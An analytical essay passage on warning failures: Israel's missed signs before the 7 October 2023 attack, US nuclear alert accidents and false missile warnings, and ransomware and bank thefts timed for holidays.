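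Israel completed the billion-dollar barrier in 2021. In May of that year, troops and sensors had easily stopped some small attempts to cross, according to The Jerusalem Post. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's inquiries found that confidence in the barrier then led the army to station fewer troops there. The underground wall also led Hamas to plan an attack above ground.

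Southern Command, the army headquarters responsible for Gaza, assumed that at worst about 70 attackers would cross at two places. Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, reports that planners allowed for up to eight crossing points, while Hamas had more than 60 routes. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on the night of the attack, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. That was almost ten soldiers for each of the 70 expected attackers, but about 5,000 attackers came, more than seven for each soldier.

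The army also assumed that it would get some warning before Hamas started a war and would have time to send reinforcements. In *Redefining vigilance*, Baram and Ben Israel therefore see the attack as a failure of Israel's doctrine of early warning as well as its intelligence.

### The night of 6 to 7 October

On the evening of 5 October, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the army that Israeli SIM cards were becoming active in northern Gaza. A phone with an Israeli card would keep working after its owner crossed the border. By 04:30 on 7 October, about 45 cards were active, according to the Shin Bet's *Communiqué à la presse* (2025), a summary of its own inquiry. Most other times below come from The Jerusalem Post.

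- 21:00, 6 October: Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, and the Gaza Division's intelligence officer learned of the activations.
- 00:00: Finkelman and his intelligence chief considered three explanations: a minor attack, a drill, or a raid by at most a few dozen fighters. They planned a fuller assessment for 10:00, which Finkelman later moved up to 03:00.
- About 01:00: The Shin Bet reported that Hamas seemed to be preparing for an emergency but probably did not want a war.
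- Between 02:00 and 03:00: An aide woke Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, who ordered more drones and intelligence collection, but without urgency.
- 03:03: The Shin Bet sent a notice that Hamas might be planning offensive action.
- 04:00: Halevi discussed the situation with Finkelman and Oded Basiuk, the head of operations.
- 04:15 to 05:40: Finkelman called back brigade commanders, but not the battalion commanders who lead soldiers in the field.
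- 04:30: The head of the Shin Bet, Ronen Bar, met his regional chiefs, who prepared for a local raid or kidnapping.
- 06:29: Hamas fired a massive rocket barrage and invaded.

The Shin Bet sent the 03:03 notice to the army, the police and the National Security Council. It described the activations as unusual but gave no time or size for an attack. The police received it only at 07:03 because of an update to the Shin Bet's transmission system, according to a police investigation described in L'Orient Today's *Oct. 7*. Police officers said they probably would not have raised their readiness anyway, because the Shin Bet had not marked the notice as an emergency.

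Commanders wanted to raise readiness without Hamas noticing. They feared that visible moves would reveal that Israel was tracking the SIM cards, or would provoke an attack. Channel 12 published findings, reported by Israel National News, that describe an instruction not to move tanks or scramble aircraft. Finkelman also asked for another battery of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defense system, but no one carried out the order.

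The only force known to have moved to the border was a Shin Bet team of about a dozen people. Halevi ordered an aircraft moved to a base closer to Gaza, but air force and operations staff did not think the order was urgent and scheduled the move for about 08:00.

Israel had about nine and a half hours between the 21:00 report and the attack, nearly as long as the ten hours of warning it had in 1973. But the 1973 warning was that war would start that day, and no report in 2023 was as definite.

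### Why the signs looked routine

Hamas activated 38 SIM cards during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, but did not attack either time. Shin Bet staff compared the new activations before the 7 October attack with those of 2022 and concluded that they were probably routine. Shoval (2025), in *Failure in handling intelligence*, reports that Israel later learned Hamas had considered attacking on both earlier occasions.

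The earlier activations were therefore false alarms about an attack but may have been accurate signs of preparation for one, like Oster's warnings to the Dutch. The Jerusalem Post reported that captured documents and prisoners revealed that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Military Intelligence had warned of danger in April 2023, but when no attack came, officials considered the warning a false alarm and a waste of resources.

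Two precedents without an attack are weak evidence of safety. The rule of thumb used earlier for Egypt's call-ups would put the chance of attack on the third occasion at one in four. Officials told commanders that similar activations had happened many times. If that meant 20 precedents without an attack, the estimate would fall to about 5%. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that the enemy is postponing an attack rather than abandoning it.

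The SIM cards were one of at least five signs that night. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) lists the others as unusual movements by rocket units, changes in the deployment of anti-tank units, suspicious activity by senior Hamas officials, and movement near a bunker used by Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief. Details that military censors cleared in November 2026 show that Israel had detected Deif entering an underground emergency shelter. Intelligence officials found a separate explanation for each sign.

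Judging signs one at a time can hide a serious danger. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 1,000, and each of five independent signs is three times as likely before an attack as on other nights. One sign raises the chance to only 0.3%, but all five together raise it to about 20%.

The real signs were not independent, however, because fear of an Israeli strike could have caused all of them. Leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, and documents captured later show that Hamas expected an Israeli attack after the holidays. If that fear would produce all five signs about as often as a planned invasion would, seeing them together does little to show which of the two caused them. Other signs were reassuring, including reports of normal routine from the Shin Bet's human sources in Gaza.

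In July 2022 Finkelman concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only by disguising its preparations as a drill or by leading Israel to think they were prompted by fear of an Israeli attack. According to reporting that Zitun cites, he himself misread the preparations in both ways at about 03:00 on 7 October.

The inquiries started from a night that ended in an attack, so they cannot show how strongly the five signs pointed to one. Judging that would require counting the nights when the same signs appeared together and no attack followed.

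### The holiday and the choice of date

The attack came on a Saturday that was also the holiday of Simchat Torah. Hamas had organized riots at the border on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday, 6 October, was quiet. One intelligence officer told investigators there had been nothing to write in the daily report. Some commanders took the chance to leave the area for the first time in weeks, and others brought their children to spend the holiday on base. The head of Military Intelligence, Aharon Haliva, was on vacation and did not join that night's consultations.

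The border was thinly defended for reasons besides the holiday. Three months earlier, according to Zitun, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had ordered the military to shift its focus to Iran, the West Bank and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The army had already reduced its border force because it trusted the barrier. It is unclear from the figure of 671 soldiers how many more would have been there on an ordinary weekday.

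Hamas planned to invade during the Jewish holidays in autumn 2022, and then at Passover in 2023, but postponed the attack to better prepare its elite force. The military intelligence inquiry, quoted in Ynetnews' *What we've learned*, found that Hamas considered itself only 85% ready at the end of 2022. The repeated choice of Jewish holidays suggests that Hamas may have wanted to face fewer soldiers.

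The Shin Bet names three other influences on the decision to attack: the treatment of Palestinian prisoners, a belief that Israeli society was weakening, and Israeli conduct at the Temple Mount, a Jerusalem site holy to Jews and Muslims. Shoval notes that the army, by contrast, dates the decision to before Israel's internal turmoil. The mass protests over the government's judicial reform began in January 2023, so they cannot be why Hamas planned an attack for 2022, though they may have encouraged it to go ahead in 2023.

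Postponing the attack gave Hamas time to train, and each quiet holiday made the next one look safer to Israel. In Axelrod's terms, the risk of waiting was that Israel would discover the plan and so ruin it. Israel obtained versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 and named it "Jericho Wall," but did not prepare for it.

### The observers and analysts who had warned

According to JNS, which cited the Israeli news site Walla, border observers had reported attempts to damage the barrier, and their reports reached the Gaza Division and Southern Command. Reservists told Walla that the army could have quickly reinforced the fence if it had acted on the reports. An army inquiry described in Israel National News' *10/7 inquiries* found that the division did not interpret unusual movements at the border as preparations for an attack.

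Hanauer and Connell (2024) conclude that many observers and junior analysts correctly warned of a large attack and that their superiors ignored them. Their report, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, partly blames a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from women. The observers had seen the preparations and reported them, so fatigue of the kind Mackworth studied was not the main problem.

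The best-known warnings came from V., a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. She noticed that Hamas was practicing the Jericho Wall plan. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Shortly before the attack, V. wrote that Jericho Wall was no longer "a plan only on paper."

The army's account, as The Jerusalem Post reports it, is more favorable to the officers who doubted her. V. never predicted when the invasion would come, and because no invasion had followed her warnings in 2022, most colleagues thought she was being overly dramatic. She was also working on her own initiative in a unit whose main job was to collect intelligence rather than analyze it.

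One of the army's inquiries states that nobody detected any sign of the attack in advance. That fits the other evidence only if it means that nobody predicted an attack on that date. A warning without a date could have justified repairing the fence and planning for more than 70 attackers, though not canceling leave for a year and a half.

The problem may have continued after the attack. In August 2026, the October Council, a group representing bereaved families and survivors, reported that observers and soldiers were still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*). The council has campaigned for an independent inquiry, so its report is a critic's account rather than an official finding.

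### How the attackers disabled the border defenses

Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras and other observation equipment at the start of the attack. Drones also struck the remote-controlled guns and the communications towers linking the border equipment to the operations rooms. The army therefore simultaneously lost much of its view of the border and its ability to fire remotely. Some attackers broke through the fence while others flew over it on gliders.

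With many of the cameras gone, commanders could not easily tell how large the attack was. The Gaza Division collapsed within hours, but the military's leaders did not immediately realize it. Halevi first asked the division commander about a possible tunnel, according to Israel National News, although the attackers used none to cross.

### Who investigated whom

The army and the Shin Bet each investigated themselves, although the Shin Bet's panel included outsiders as well as former senior officials. Both published summaries in early 2025 and kept much of the material secret. The army's inquiries assigned no personal blame and did not examine political leaders' decisions.

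A panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 army investigations and rejected five, including the one on the night before the attack, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding top brass accountable* (2025). The panel also rejected the investigation of the operations branch under Shlomi Binder, who had since become head of Military Intelligence. Accounts of that night based on the army's first version therefore deserve some caution, although the Shin Bet's summary supports their main outline.

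Politicians and security chiefs blame each other. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that Netanyahu's office said Bar should have woken him. The Shin Bet says Israel's policy of buying calm, which included letting Qatari money into Gaza, allowed Hamas to grow stronger. Qatar denies that its aid went to Hamas. A more serious allegation appeared in September 2026. i24NEWS's *Lawmakers react to new bombshell report that Netanyahu was warned* (2026) describes an investigation alleging that United Arab Emirates leaders had warned Netanyahu of a major operation and that he did not tell the security chiefs. No official inquiry has established this.

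A state commission could question both sides. On 25 November 2026, Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create one, but the bill must pass three more readings (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026). Critics of the government warn that the delay increases the risk of lost evidence and confused testimony (Helm, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, 2026).

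### Habituation, belief and technology

The evidence for habituation is stronger here than in 1973. Shin Bet staff explicitly compared the SIM activations with an earlier episode that had passed quietly, and Military Intelligence had counted its April 2023 warning as a mistake. But officials spent much of the night discussing the signs, and some suspected an attack.

Israeli officials misjudged the size of the attack, and the belief that Hamas was deterred explains this mistake better than habituation does. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, which seemed to confirm the belief. Because the Shin Bet had never treated Jericho Wall, Hamas's plan for a large-scale assault, as a realistic threat, even its officers who feared an attack prepared for a raid. Habituation probably reinforced the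 belief that Hamas was deterred, and it is hard to separate their effects without knowing how the officials reasoned at the time.

Technology both helped and weakened Israel's defences. A tool the Shin Bet had developed produced the signs behind the 03:03 notice, the clearest warning of the night. But trust in the barrier had led to a smaller garrison, and electronic collection had left gaps that few human sources could fill. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Roni Numa, a retired general investigating the army's handling of Jericho Wall, as saying that some people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts. He was speaking at a public event, before his panel had completed its work.

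### What better monitoring could have changed

Hamas told dozens of its members about the plan on Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight, according to the army inquiry described by Ynetnews. Unit 8200's policy was to track senior leaders, not ordinary fighters. It had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios a year earlier, according to a New York Times report cited by JNS. Watching ordinary fighters might have shown which of the two explanations for the five signs was right, because fighters who fear an air strike have reason to scatter and hide, while fighters about to invade must gather near the border.

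Israel also failed to combine information it already had. Two signs that Military Intelligence detected never reached the Shin Bet's assessment, and Shin Bet staff did not use a warning model they had updated two months earlier for the holidays. Army investigators thought a single authority with all the information would probably have issued a warning. Israel National News reported that the Turgeman panel also concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence.

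A better warning would still have required a faster response. At about 04:00, Halevi ordered aircraft to be moved. Even if he had known the exact time of the attack, they would have left too late unless he had also made the order urgent.

The cost-loss rule shows how the belief about Hamas and the wish to protect sources could discourage action. In the earlier example, a night of full readiness has a cost of 1 and a small raid causes a loss of 50, so the rule favours readiness when the chance of a raid is above 2%. If commanders also see a 50% chance of exposing an intelligence source worth 20, the cost rises to 11 and the threshold to 22%. But if they think the attack could be large enough for readiness to prevent a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1%, even with the risk to the source included.

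The army inquiry concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing their sources. They could, for example, have recalled the battalion commanders and woken the soldiers already on base. It is uncertain whether a few hundred prepared soldiers could have stopped 5,000 attackers. The investigators suggested only that a warning might have disrupted the invasion.

Bob reports in *IDF Chief Zamir proposes sweeping reforms after October 7 failures* that Eyal Zamir, who replaced Halevi, has since proposed putting more troops and tanks on the border and reducing holiday leave. These measures would help even if Israel missed the next warning, but it would have to pay for them every day.

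## Nuclear forces kept ready to launch: costs, accidents and false warnings

For most of the 1960s, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. American planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy their bombers on the ground and leave too few to retaliate, whereas Israel had time to recover from its losses in 1973.

In 1958 General Thomas Power began testing airborne alert. He headed the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. Burr (2010), in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*, explains that Power wanted insurance against Soviet intercontinental missiles. He also thought that bombers in the air would strengthen American diplomacy, and they would be closer to their targets if the United States struck first. The fear of Soviet missiles rested partly on bad estimates. In 1960 Air Force intelligence predicted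 that the Soviet Union would have 288 intercontinental missiles by 1962, but it had 56.

Each alert posture assumed a different warning time:

| Alert posture | Warning time needed |
|---|---|
| Bombers in the air | None |
| Bombers on the ground, with crews nearby | About 15 minutes |
| Land-based missiles, launched before the attack arrives | Most of the 30-minute flight of a Soviet land-based missile |
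| Submarines hidden at sea | None |

Radars in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and satellites later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes. But a radar system of the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles fired by submarines off the American coast. Such an attack could have destroyed bombers whose crews needed 15 minutes to take off.

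### Bombers in the air

Operation Chrome Dome, the best-known airborne-alert program, began in November 1961. The U.S. Strategic Air Command (SAC) at times had 12 armed bombers in the air at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it flew as many as 75 armed flights a day. One route crossed the Atlantic to the Mediterranean and another circled Canada. Each mission lasted about 24 hours, and crews refueled in midair.

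Keeping twelve bombers constantly in the air takes about 105,000 flight hours a year, not counting those of the tankers that refuel them. SAC's first test in 1958 did not show how much this would wear the fleet.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, found that the breakup pulled safety pins out of one bomb and started a sequence of steps that normally required a crew member. That bomb came down by parachute, and a single switch, still set to "safe," prevented a nuclear explosion. The same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

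The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery it needed. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside. This bomb was not close to exploding, but its switch showed that a crash could defeat the device that had kept the first one from detonating.

Five years later, on 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and the Navy searched for 11 weeks before it recovered the fourth bomb from the sea.

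The last accident happened on 21 January 1968 near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The crew of a B-52 had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source, and the cabin filled with smoke. Six of the seven men bailed out and survived. The plane's four nuclear bombs broke up on the sea ice, and cleanup crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water.

SAC ended Chrome Dome the next day. The Defense Department later attributed the decision to the accidents, particularly Palomares and Thule; the rising cost of keeping bombers in the air; and the arrival of land-based missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. This explanation appears in a Defense Department list of accidents that the Center for Defense Information reprinted with its own comments in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). The missiles had probably done most to reduce the flights,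 since SAC had already cut airborne alert to four bombers by the time of Palomares, and the Thule accident led it to end the remaining flights.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

After 1968 most of the American nuclear force on land depended on warning. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, analyzed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to SAC and the Pentagon. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, counted the telephone conferences that officers held about unusual readings. In the 18 months from January 1979, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. On four occasions they brought in more senior people, but they had never called the conference that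 would include the president.

One of the four occasions was 3 October 1979. At 4 a.m. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, was told by telephone that a West Coast radar had detected a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Odom wrote that day in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that it was "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Under the rules, the duty officer should have brought in the defense secretary, but the officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the missile and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

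The warning of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because it came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was testing a computer when the simulation somehow reached the live display, which showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. In a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained why officers doubted the warning. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there saw signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

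Ten fighters took off anyway, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness, but Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bombers and missiles went on full alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary warnings. Brown had access to the military's records within days, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

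At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

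Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. The episode still lasted 33 minutes, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

The cause was a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its lines to the other command posts. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD could not see the error because its own display received data by another route.

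On 6 June, the program NORAD had installed to catch the error failed to catch it, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. SAC crews started their engines again and did not stand down for 17 minutes, although NORAD had dismissed the warning within about four. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, considers this response hard to justify because everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. He argues that the officers gave too much weight to their checklists and a screen of random numbers, even though the sensor data in front of them showed no attack.

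Hart and Goldwater, by contrast, called SAC's first response prudent. Starting an engine costs little and is easy to reverse, while a bomber whose crew waits for certainty may not escape. By the cost-loss rule, even a very small chance of attack could justify starting the engines. SAC nevertheless raised its threshold afterward by telling duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before sending out the crews.

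In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown also told Carter that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from causing officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy able to insert such data could create confusion deliberately and strike during it.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

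Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning center, had less than half an hour to advise his superiors before the supposed missiles would arrive. Tensions were high at the time, with the United States about to place new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

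Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radars, which should have detected any missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

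Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and there were several levels of command above him. Chatham House suggests that if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command preparing the system to pass on a launch order. His decision prevented one step toward war, but it is unclear how many more would have been needed to start one.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 began with a real rocket, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar crew saw it rise over the Barents Sea and separate into sections, much as a Trident missile from an American submarine would. A Trident could have reached Russia in ten minutes, according to Frontline's *a close call*. The scientists had notified 30 countries, including Russia, but nobody told the radar crew. Some Russian officers also knew of a scenario in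 which a single missile exploding at high altitude would blind their radars before a larger attack, so one rocket could still mean an attack. Within minutes the Russians saw that it was heading away from their country.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time, and some Western writers have called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. Podvig told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, and that officials may have staged the scene with the briefcase afterward. The Kremlin had a motive for staging it, since the war in Chechnya was making Russia's military look weak. Without the official records, it is impossible to say who is right.

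### The missile crews

American missile officers work 24-hour shifts in pairs in underground control centers, waiting for a launch order that has never come. In April 2013, after a poor inspection result, commanders at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota took 17 missile officers off duty, and one commander wrote of "rot" in the crew force. The same year, a RAND study for the Air Force found signs of burnout among people who worked with the missiles, though its sample was small.

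In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly exam. It suspended 92 of them, about half the base's total, and later removed nine commanders. The passing score was 90%, but commanders used the results to decide promotions, so officers who could have passed honestly cheated to get 100%.

Missile crews could not prove their skill by launching missiles, so commanders had come to judge them by their exam scores. Test targets help airport screeners stay watchful, but they could fail in the same way if supervisors rewarded perfect scores.

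The Air Force changed the exams to pass or fail, offered bonus pay, and spent more on staff and repairs. A wider review that year found that three missile bases shared one set of tools for attaching warheads, sending it to each other by FedEx. Such neglect makes it hard to blame the low morale on constant readiness alone. Submarine crews also waited for a launch order that never came, but the Navy's own cheating scandal in 2014 involved instructors who trained sailors to run nuclear reactors.

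### Can disciplined organizations prevent accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly linked, so that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, however, found that organizations could run dangerous systems with very few accidents if their leaders put safety first and they built in backups, trained constantly and learned from mistakes.

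Sagan had expected the evidence to support the optimists but concluded that it favored Perrow. One of his examples was Thule, where SAC kept a bomber circling to check whether the base's warning radar had been destroyed. The bomber that crashed in 1968 was on this mission. If one of its bombs had exploded near the base, the United States could have lost the radar and the bomber together, as it would have in a Soviet attack. A precaution against a false warning could therefore have caused one. The test messages that the faulty chip corrupted in 1980 were also a precaution.

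Brown, however, told Carter after the November 1979 incident that the system corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. No false warning has ever led to a nuclear launch. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* reports that the Russian military made a similar claim about the 1995 incident. The Air Force also learned something between the two American incidents, since NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. Still, it learned less than optimists would predict. Brown had assured Carter that this kind of incident could not happen again, but a different fault set off new warnings seven months after the first.

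The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion so far is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The Defense Department lists 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if each accident had carried a 9% chance of an explosion, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of the 32 caused one. In many of the early accidents the nuclear material was not inside the bomb, so those accidents are even weaker evidence about the risk from later weapons.

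The false warnings are better evidence for backups. If satellites and radars each showed a false attack for ten minutes once a year, at random, the two would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. This assumes that nothing can deceive both at once. Sagan pointed out that a display might malfunction during a Soviet missile test, when the sensors would be detecting real launches. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in training, and one looked threatening enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

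Political tension could also make a false warning more believable. Suppose a display like the one in November 1979 is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. If officers put the chance of attack at one in a million on an ordinary day and one in 100 during a crisis, the display would raise it to 0.1% on the ordinary day and 91% during the crisis. All the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came outside an immediate crisis, so the calm response to them is limited evidence of how officers would respond during one.

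Judging by these cases, the optimists are right that trained people with independent data can catch most errors, but Sagan is also right that backups create new errors and that near misses do not prove a system is safe. Sandia's engineers had acknowledged that safety was not guaranteed in 1959, when they described nuclear safety as "playing percentages" for as long as the military wanted its weapons ready for use.

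### Forces that can wait

Launching missiles on a warning requires much stronger evidence than starting an engine. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, M the extra loss from waiting if it is, and W the loss from launching if it is not, which would mean starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching is the better choice only when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, or when

p > W/(W + M).

If W is nine times M, the threshold is 90%, and the 91% in the crisis example would justify a launch. Now suppose the country also has submarines that can retaliate after any attack. Losing the land-based missiles then matters less, so M falls. If W is now 99 times M, the threshold rises to 99%, and the president should wait at 91%. Better sensors could also prevent this mistaken launch, but with the submarines, preventing it doesn't depend on anyone judging the warning correctly.

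A hidden submarine also removes much of the attacker's timing advantage, because it is as hard to destroy on a holiday as on any other day. The defender still has to keep enough submarines at sea, which is expensive, and those in port remain vulnerable. Someone must also survive to give the order to launch. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many American command posts and sensors soon after the first warning, leaving the country to depend mostly on aircraft that had taken off in time.

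Silos offered similar protection at first, and when the Defense Department ended airborne alert, it cited missiles that could survive an attack. But Soviet missiles became more accurate, and by the late 1970s American war plans included an option to launch the land-based missiles while an attack was under way. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and a leading critic of this option, argued that it weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming an attack before responding.

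### Launch postures in 2026

The United States still keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes of a presidential order, and it keeps submarines at sea. Its bombers came off continuous ground alert in 1991. The Defense Department's 2022 review of nuclear policy said that the country can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so.

Russia also keeps land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, some of them on trucks, which are harder to find than silos. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile attack as one of the conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. This permits a launch on warning but does not require one. Podvig said in 2020 that the standard Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching. Russia inherited a semi-automatic Soviet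 system for retaliating if its leaders were dead or out of contact.

Critics such as Blair and former defense secretary William Perry have called for the United States to stop keeping its land-based missiles ready for immediate launch, or to give them up, because a false warning could lead a president to use them. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy rejects the claim that the false warnings nearly caused a war. Supporters of the missiles add that an enemy would have to hit 400 silos and 45 control centers to destroy them, an attack too large to mistake for an accident.

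Some proposals call for storing the warheads separately or physically blocking the launchers, which would give leaders hours or days to discover an error. The main objection is that both countries might race to restore their missiles in a crisis, and the one that finished first could be tempted to strike while it had the advantage. Each country would also find it hard to verify that the other's missiles were still disabled.

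A president could avoid the race by leaving the missiles as they are and removing launch on warning from the war plans. A false warning would then be much less likely to cause a war, and there would be nothing to restore in a crisis. But Russia could not verify the change, and a later president could reverse it in a day.

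## Cyberattacks at weekends, on holidays and during staff shortages

A company's network may be easier to attack on a holiday, because the people who would respond are at home. Ransomware attackers encrypt an organization's files and demand money to restore them. They can often choose when to encrypt the files, because they have usually been inside the network for days.

### From break-in to encryption

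*Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of attacks that Mandiant, a Google-owned company, investigated in 2025. Intruders most often got in through a software flaw, typically in a firewall or a remote-access system. They then installed tools that let them return, obtained administrators' passwords, mapped the network and spread to other machines. In about 77% of cases they also appeared to steal data, which they could threaten to publish. They often deleted backups before encrypting files, sometimes on hundreds of machines.

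Encryption is the stage of an attack that is impossible to miss, so an intruder who is ready on Wednesday might wait until Saturday, when fewer people can disconnect machines before the damage spreads. Waiting also gives the defender more time to find the intruder. If the defender has a 10% chance of finding the intruder each day, a three-day wait gives the attack a 27% chance of failing. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a Saturday attack is worth at least 37% more to the intruder than a Wednesday one.

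An intruder who stays in a network for a long time is not necessarily waiting for a good moment to strike. *Ransomware Rebounds* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median time from first access to encryption fell from 21 days in 2017–2019 to six days in 2023. In 2023 the median was about six days when intruders stole data and less than two when they did not, so they probably spent much of the time carrying out the attack rather than waiting.

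A quiet period that ends on a holiday is better evidence that attackers choose when to strike. *Why Most Ransomware Attacks Occur "After Hours"* (Heinemeyer, 2026) describes an attack on an unnamed client of Darktrace, which sells monitoring software. The intruders got in more than a week before Christmas, took over two servers that check users' identities, and went quiet. They resumed on the evening of 24 December and began encrypting files in the early hours of Christmas Day. Darktrace's software had raised alerts at every stage, but an overstretched security team had not acted on them, so the staff shortage that mattered most was in the working days before the holiday.

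### Three attacks near holidays

One of the best-documented weekend thefts began on the evening of Thursday, 4 February 2016, when hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the bank kept dollars. It was morning in New York, and Bangladesh's Friday-Saturday weekend was about to begin. The hackers had disabled the printer that recorded such orders. When staff in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, the New York Fed was closed for the weekend.

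The Federal Reserve had blocked most of the orders, but $81 million had reached a bank in Manila, where Monday was a holiday for the Lunar New Year. The closures gave the thieves more than four days, but the branch also let people withdraw most of the money when it reopened on Tuesday, despite having already received a request to freeze it.

The hackers, whom American prosecutors link to North Korea, had been in the network for about a year, and accomplices had opened the Manila accounts the previous May, so they could have struck in many other weeks. If about five Mondays a year are holidays in the Philippines, only about 2% of working days would have offered the same run of closures. Other convenient dates would also have looked deliberate, so the chance of a coincidence is higher than that, but planning is still the more likely explanation.

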